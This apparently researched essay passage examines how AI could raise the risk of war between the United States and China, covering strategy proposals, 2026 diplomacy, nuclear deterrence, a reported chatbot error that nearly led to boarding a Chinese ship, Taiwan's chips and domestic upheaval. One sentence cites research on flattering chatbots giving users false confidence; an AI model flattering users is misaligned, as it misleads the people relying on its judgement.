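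Other RAND researchers want to make an attack pointless. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter adversaries' military uses of AI. They want the United States to avoid disaster however AI develops and to keep its options open afterwards, rather than try to win the AI race or slow it down.

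In the model, this strategy would reduce both the benefit of attacking the United States and the loss Washington expects if a rival gets AGI first. It would do less to reassure China, which might see a well-protected American programme as one it could no longer stop. It also does little to reduce the danger of losing control of AI.

Mazarr's own proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, tries to deal with this by adding a formal commitment from the United States and China not to attack each other's AI programmes. The two would also cooperate against shared threats, such as terrorists using AI to develop biological weapons, and each would invest in intelligence about the other's progress and in protecting its own infrastructure and society. The United States would keep investing in AI to avoid falling decisively behind. Mazarr accepts that promises would not be enough on their own, given how little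 the two governments trust each other, and relies most on resilience. His strategy depends on AI advancing gradually. If one state suddenly gained a large lead, the promise not to attack would matter most and be hardest to keep.

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could make a different promise credible, that it would not trample its rivals even if it could. A state can "tie its hands" by making promises that would be damaging to break. The damage is usually to the state's reputation, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit. An aggressive government could also pretend to be restrained until it had the advantage it wanted.

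Patell and Guest therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", actions that would make trampling very difficult or impossible. Other measures they list include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how AI models behave, and using hardware to keep AI systems from acquiring certain capabilities. They concede that credible restraint is hard to achieve if everyone is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, but think it becomes more feasible when rivals are uncertain. The table supports this view as long as leaders expect heavy losses from war. A state that would lose half of everything in dispute in a war needs to trust only that it will otherwise keep about a twentieth.

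Rendall and colleagues would rather prevent the race. They argue that an all-out race would lead to less safety research and more secrecy, and that the winner might lose control of the AI it had built. They acknowledge that an international limit on superintelligence would be hard to verify, and put more hope in joint research on AI safety, which could help whichever country developed superintelligence first, even if other cooperation failed.

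### American and Chinese diplomacy in 2026

The two governments began to discuss these risks more seriously in 2026. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May and, according to CNAS, told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, from Tsinghua University's security research centre, CISS, describes this as an agreement to launch a dialogue between the governments. In September, China's commerce ministry announced that the first session had taken place during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

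Xi then made a state visit to Washington. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue"; "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The two sides also agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The Chinese version, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes, is almost identical but uses "AI" throughout. Both governments said the next round of talks would take place by the end of November.

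Before Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he hoped to create a channel for the US and China to warn each other about risks, and to exchange standards for testing AI models (ifeng, *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”*, 2026). The day after the meeting, Bessent announced the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

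The Chinese account is less specific. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi as saying that AI should always remain under human control, but it does not mention military decisions. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work in practice (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's Caixin commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round of the dialogue as due that month. Abiri wanted the two countries to discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

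These steps address misjudgement more than the commitment problem. An incident channel could help a government explain that it had not ordered an attack and that an AI system had malfunctioned. Human control over military operations could reduce the risk of an accidental war. But neither step limits how powerful the two countries' AI may become, lets either inspect the other's programme, or binds the stronger state to restraint later.

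Competition has continued alongside the talks. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes warm relations between the two leaders but unresolved disputes over chips and export controls. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

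## Weapons, misjudgement, resources and domestic upheaval

A new technology could lead great powers to war without changing which of them is strongest. It could make attack easier or cause governments to misjudge who would win. It could also make a state depend on supplies that a rival can cut off, or cause unrest at home that leaders try to calm by provoking a dispute abroad. These dangers would exist even if AI spread through every leading economy at the same pace.

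In 2025 Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak of RAND surveyed the routes from AI to war in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The conclusion in their title, *Six ways AI could cause the next big war, and why it probably won't*, agrees with Burdette and Demelash's low estimate of the likelihood of preventive attack. The historical evidence is much stronger for some of these routes than for others.

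### Weapons that favour attack

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account of the offence–defence balance in 1978. He asked how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. Suppose two rivals each spend 100. If an attacker needs three times the defender's spending to win, either state could protect itself with about 33, so both are safe. If an attacker needs only 70 percent, a state facing forces worth 100 must spend 143. Its rival must then spend 204, and no level of spending makes both safe. When attack is easy, the side that strikes first also has an advantage, and there is less time to negotiate.

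The outbreak of war in 1914 is the usual example. Most European general staffs believed in attacking quickly, which the political scientist Stephen Van Evera called the "cult of the offensive". Railways made speed seem essential, because an army that assembled first could attack before its enemy was ready. Germany planned to defeat France in about six weeks and then move its troops east before Russia had finished mobilising. It needed about 11,000 trains to carry some three million men to their assembly points. The plan also required troops to seize the Belgian fortress and rail junction of Liège within days, so Germany could not mobilise and then wait for diplomacy.

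In *War by Time-Table* (1969), A. J. P. Taylor argued that the mobilisation timetables had trapped the statesmen. On 1 August 1914 Kaiser Wilhelm, who thought Britain might keep France neutral, told Moltke to send the whole army against Russia. Moltke answered that he could not improvise the deployment of millions of men. A German railway general, Hermann von Staabs, later published a book to show that the railways could have managed the change. Trachtenberg makes a more fundamental objection, that the politicians knew general mobilisation meant war when they ordered it. If he is right, the timetables left the politicians less time at the end of the crisis, but the decision was still theirs.

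The weapons of 1914 favoured defence. Machine guns and barbed wire stopped infantry, and French trains carried troops from the eastern frontier to the Marne faster than the Germans could march there. If belief in the offensive helped cause the war, it was because soldiers misread the technology.

Keir Lieber, a political scientist at Georgetown University, doubts that beliefs about the balance mattered much either. In *War and the Engineers* (2005) he examined railways, the new guns of the nineteenth century, tanks and nuclear weapons, and found that leaders seldom went to war because they thought technology favoured attack. Hitler, for example, ordered an attack in the west in 1939 when his generals doubted it could succeed. In a 2007 article Lieber added that German leaders in 1914 chose to fight even though they did not expect a short, easy war. Moltke's prediction of a long war supports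 this argument. But Germany's plan still relied on beating France quickly, and planners may have clung to that hope because they saw no way to win a long war.

Statistical tests of offence-defence theory have produced conflicting results. Karen Ruth Adams found that great powers attacked one another more often in periods when offence had the advantage, while Gortzak, Haftel and Sweeney found little support for the theory. Both results depend on judging whether the weapons of each period favoured attack or defence, and scholars have never agreed on how to do that.

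AI could favour either attackers or defenders in a conventional war. In Ukraine, cheap drones have made it hard for troops to mass for an attack without being seen, which has mostly helped the defender. It would be more serious if AI made it possible to prevent nuclear retaliation. Nuclear powers deter one another because each could still strike back after a surprise attack, using weapons on submarines, mobile launchers or aircraft. A state that could destroy all of these weapons would have a very large offensive advantage.

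*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes how this might happen. AI could make it much easier to find warheads, missiles and submarines, and autonomous weapons could quickly disable those weapons or their command systems. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) adds that governments may be unable to adapt in time. The United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031, and plans to use the class until late in the century. If AI greatly speeds up science, rivals could find several ways to track these submarines while they are in service.

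In the Perry World House and RAND volume, Fearon doubts that AGI could make a disarming strike reliable, because the task is too complex and no government could test it beforehand under real conditions. The defender could also use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or build other delivery systems. Even a state far ahead in wealth and conventional forces could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

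Some arithmetic supports him. The table assumes that an attacker must destroy 100 launchers and that its chance of destroying each is independent of the others.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 5 | 0.6 percent |
| 99 percent | 1 | 37 percent |
| 99.9 percent | 0.1 | 90 percent |

An attacker would need almost perfect weapons and intelligence to be fairly confident of escaping retaliation, and better sensors alone are unlikely to provide them. That requirement would not hold if one flaw let the attacker disable many launchers at once, for example by attacking the command system. AI's ability to find software flaws is therefore more worrying here than its ability to spot missiles in satellite images.

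Lieber is less reassuring about nuclear forces than about other weapons. He and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that accurate missiles and better sensors were already making arsenals easier to destroy. Governments may also act on fear before any state is able to destroy a rival's arsenal. Mueller points out in the Perry World House and RAND volume that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI. Miles Brundage, another contributor, warns that a state that thinks its deterrent is about to fail may feel an "imperative to strike first". But its rival could still retaliate, and the state would have safer options, such as building more launchers.

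A government that feared losing its commanders in a surprise attack might let a machine order retaliation, which could create a new danger. The Soviet Union partly did this with a system called Perimeter. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) reports survey experiments in which some participants, including policymakers, found nuclear threats more credible when launch was automated. The threats also raised fear of the state that made them and, in some cases, of accidental escalation. The threatening government would benefit at once, but harms such as a rival's higher military spending would come years later. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither country can inspect the other's launch systems.

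AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that AI will not start a nuclear war soon. That is probably right if it means that a machine will not launch missiles by itself, but people could still start a war because they trusted a false warning.

Jervis thought the danger also depended on whether states could tell offensive forces from defensive ones. In their chapter of the Perry World House and RAND volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that this is especially hard with AI because military and civilian systems often work identically. To verify any limit, inspectors would have to see a state's military and economic secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military systems recognisable, for instance through distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks. Companies might join to win government contracts,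 but states would have less reason to join the more they had to hide.

### Wrong estimates of strength and intent

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars begin when two governments disagree about their relative strength. Fearon's bargaining example makes this idea precise. Two states dispute a stake worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. They can always find a settlement if their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to no more than 120 percent. If each thinks it has a 65 percent chance, each expects 55 from fighting, and no division of 100 can satisfy both.

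Untested weapons make such errors more likely, but the errors can also favour peace. In 1937 British planners expected German bombers to kill about 600,000 people in the first two months of a war. Air raids and missiles killed about 60,000 British civilians in all of the Second World War. Fear of bombing was one reason Britain made concessions to Hitler, so the overestimate helped to postpone war. Misjudgement leads to war mainly when governments overrate their own weapons or underrate the damage they will suffer.

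AI could cause either kind of error, because a rival's capability is hard to measure. Sarah Kreps, in the Perry World House and RAND volume, thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI in which nobody knows what rivals can do. She would therefore prefer a faster, more open race, after which AI might help governments predict one another. Brundage replies that competition makes states and companies cut corners on safety. Rivals who expect a military advantage also have strong reasons to avoid the openness that Kreps's solution depends on.

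Armed forces already use AI to make decisions faster. According to GZERO Media (2026), the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson found that the US military's Maven Smart System could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. Commanders still make the final decision, but Manson says they are gradually losing the ability to check the basis for it.

Faster work is more dangerous when people don't check the results closely. Defense One (2026) describes research at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton business school, which found that people who use language models check the results less over time. They rely on the AI's judgement even when they know it is wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". Defense One also cites a Princeton paper, which found that flattering chatbots give users false confidence. Neither study tested officers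 in a crisis, who have more training but much less time.

### The report about a Chinese ship

A near miss in 2026 shows how such an error could reach a great power. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes a document that circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the document, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

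According to CNN's account, as given in Schuler (2026), *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, a Special Operations Command analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, which made it look like any other. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air. Officials cancelled the operation only after they examined the evidence more closely and found the chatbot's mistake.

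CNN relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. The US military has not confirmed the incident. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately answer questions. A Pentagon official told Europa Press that the department would not discuss specific intelligence or alleged plans but was committed to rigorous verification (*EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia*, 2026). China had not commented by then, and nobody had said whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

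Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked inspectors general, who examine misconduct inside government departments, to investigate US military AI failures. According to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), they wanted to prevent AI errors in intelligence that could prompt action "against a nuclear-armed adversary". They also criticised the Trump administration for revoking National Security Memorandum 25, which had set rules for the government's use of AI, and asked whether other serious failures had gone undisclosed.

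Their letter also mentioned an American strike at Minab in Iran, where an AI targeting system had reportedly used outdated maps. Sources told Semafor that people were responsible for that mistake (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). Former commanders said the military would have chosen such a fixed site in advance, and that it uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. AI is therefore harder to blame for Minab than for the ship.

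Boarding a merchant ship would have been a serious provocation but would probably not have led to war by itself. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of taking chemical-weapons ingredients to Iran. American forces followed it for weeks, until inspectors in Saudi Arabia found nothing. China was furious but did not retaliate militarily. However, China is far stronger now than it was in 1993, and an armed boarding during a war could have killed people on both sides. Intelligence agencies made the 1993 mistake without AI, so false reports are not new, but the 2026 case is evidence that AI can produce them quickly and convincingly.

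Officials caught the error, which is some evidence that existing checks work, but they caught it only after the aircraft had taken off. Schuler notes that American military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and have no single standard for verifying the systems' output. If an analyst can write ten times as many reports, officials will have much less time to check each one.

### Smaller wars that draw in great powers

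A Chinese ship was close to the fighting in the Iran war, although China was not taking part. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang argue in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (August 2026) that researchers who study AI and war have neglected this danger because they focus on direct confrontation between great powers.

They describe three ways in which smaller wars could raise the risk. Great powers could back opposite sides and be drawn in, for example in a conflict over the South China Sea or between India and Pakistan. Many smaller wars could erode trust between the great powers, especially if AI-made disinformation spreads. Finally, states could test military AI in these wars, learn that it works, and speed up their arms race. In 2024 there were 61 conflicts involving at least one government, the most since records began in 1946.

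Their first model multiplies four things: how often smaller wars occur, how often great powers join opposite sides, how often the resulting tension escalates, and how often efforts to calm it fail. An example with invented numbers shows how much the last factor matters. There are 60 smaller wars, with great powers on opposite sides in a tenth of them. If 5 percent of those produced a dangerous crisis each year and diplomats defused nine out of ten crises, the yearly chance of a great-power war would be about 3 percent. If AI shortened the time for decisions so that diplomats defused only eight out of ten, the chance would double.

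Kempkey and colleagues do not estimate the real figures. They judge only that each factor is likely to move in a dangerous direction, and accept that AI could also help governments manage crises. By their count, no such conflict led to a great-power war during the Cold War, which is a problem for their argument. They attribute this to careful management, helped by direct communication and by patrons who had hours to decide and could deny involvement. AI could weaken some of those safeguards. A rate of zero also seems too low if the Korean War, which began between two smaller states, counts as a great-power war.

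### Oil, chips and the fear of being cut off

New technologies often need materials that few countries have. In the early twentieth century, navies switched from coal, which Japan mined itself, to oil, of which Japan had very little. By 1941 the United States supplied about four-fifths of Japan's oil. When it froze Japanese assets that July and then stopped the oil, Japan had enough for about two years of peace or eighteen months of war. The nearest large source was the Dutch East Indies, which produced more oil than Japan used. Japan attacked them and also struck the American fleet that might have interfered.

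Dale Copeland argues that dependence on trade favours peace as long as a state expects to keep buying what it needs, but can lead to war if the state expects its suppliers to cut it off. Japan fits this well, but the United States imposed the embargo because Japan was already fighting in China and had just occupied southern Indochina. Japan's need for oil helps to explain why it attacked in December 1941, but not why it had spent years conquering its neighbours.

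Wars fought mainly to seize oil also seem to be rare. The political scientist Emily Meierding argues in *The Oil Wars Myth* (2020) that conquest is a poor way to get oil. Retreating defenders can wreck the wells, occupation is expensive, and foreign companies may refuse to invest. In the Second World War, Japan captured the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies within months and repaired many of them, but Allied submarines then sank many of the tankers carrying the oil home.

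AI depends on advanced chips. By most estimates, Taiwan makes about nine-tenths of the most advanced ones, nearly all at TSMC. The United States has restricted China's access to such chips since 2022. Taiwan lies about 160 kilometres from the Chinese coast, and China claims it as its own territory. If AI became essential to military power, China could gain from controlling Taiwan's chip factories, and the United States would have more reason to fight to prevent that.

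Chip factories would be even harder to take over than oilfields. They need Dutch lithography machines, Japanese chemicals, American software and thousands of skilled engineers, and a few weeks without spare parts could stop production. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that TSMC and ASML, the Dutch company that makes the lithography machines, could disable the machines remotely. Many people in Taiwan see the factories as a "silicon shield" because an invasion would also damage China's economy.

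American export controls make Taiwan's chip factories less of a deterrent to a Chinese attack. China still buys many ordinary chips from Taiwan, but it has largely lost legal access to the best ones. Destroying the factories would therefore set back American AI more than Chinese AI, and this difference will grow as China makes more of its own chips. A Chinese government that thought it was losing the AI race could see this as a benefit of war even if it didn't expect to capture a working factory. New TSMC plants in Arizona reduce that benefit, but they also reduce America's dependence on Taiwan and perhaps its willingness to defend the island.

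A chip embargo also puts less time pressure on its target than an oil embargo. Ships burn oil every day, so Japanese admirals could calculate when their fleet would have to stop. A data centre keeps working for years after its supplier stops selling it chips, and the buyer can use older chips, rent computing power abroad or smuggle chips in. Export controls therefore slow a rival's growth without giving it a fixed deadline.

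The dispute over Taiwan is much older than the chip industry. The United States and China came close to fighting over islands near Taiwan in the 1950s. Chips give both sides another reason to care about the outcome, but the dispute could lead to war without them.

### Upheaval at home

Rapid economic change leaves some people worse off, and governments may try to distract them with a diversionary war, a conflict abroad that leaders start because they expect it to rally support at home. Industrialisation might also have made this tactic more effective. The philosopher Ernest Gellner argued that industrial economies need mobile workers who share a language and basic schooling. States provided both and, in doing so, taught people to see themselves as members of a nation. Politicians could then appeal to national loyalty in foreign disputes.

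Historians such as Hans-Ulrich Wehler applied a similar idea to Germany before 1914. Industry had created a large working class, and in 1912 the Social Democrats became the biggest party in parliament with more than a third of the vote. These historians argued that landowners and industrialists supported a large navy and colonies partly to hold back demands for democracy at home. This explains some of Germany's naval building better than it explains its decision for war, because Bethmann expected a war to strengthen the Social Democrats.

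Russia's war with Japan in 1904 is often cited as a diversion. The interior minister, Vyacheslav Plehve, is supposed to have wanted "a small victorious war" to prevent revolution. But the story comes from his rival, Sergei Witte, and Japan started the war. Russia's defeats then helped bring on the revolution of 1905. Another great power is a poor target for a diversion because the leader needs a quick success. Such a leader would normally choose a weak opponent, as Argentina's military government thought it had done when it seized the Falkland Islands in 1982.

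Some statistical tests found that American presidents used force more often when they had domestic reasons to, while others found no such effect. Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans found in 2003 that leaders at greater risk of losing office were less likely to start an international crisis, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Rivals may also avoid provoking a leader who seems to be looking for a fight, which would hide some of the effect.

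Edward Mansfield and Jack Snyder found in 1995 that countries moving towards democracy fought more wars. They attributed this to threatened elites competing for mass support through nationalism. Vipin Narang and Rebecca Nelson later showed that much of this result depended on a few wars connected with the break-up of the Ottoman Empire.

Upheaval is more dangerous when it changes who governs. The Nazi party won less than 3 percent of the vote in 1928 and 37 percent in July 1932, after the Depression had put millions of Germans out of work. Without the slump Hitler might never have gained power, though he did not go to war to distract the unemployed, since Germany was close to full employment by 1939. The Depression was a financial collapse, not a technology transition, and it did not bring a similar government to power in Britain or the United States.

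There is some evidence that new technology can move voters in the same direction. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig found that western Europeans whose jobs were more exposed to industrial robots were more likely to vote for radical-right parties. But few of these parties have wanted a war with another great power, and none has started one.

AI could cause a larger shock if it replaced office workers across many industries within a few years, because governments would have little time to retrain people or set up new benefits. AI could also create enough wealth to compensate displaced workers, which neither the Depression nor a failing industry did. The risk of war would depend on who gained power in the countries that handled the change badly, and on whether those countries were strong enough to challenge a nuclear-armed rival.
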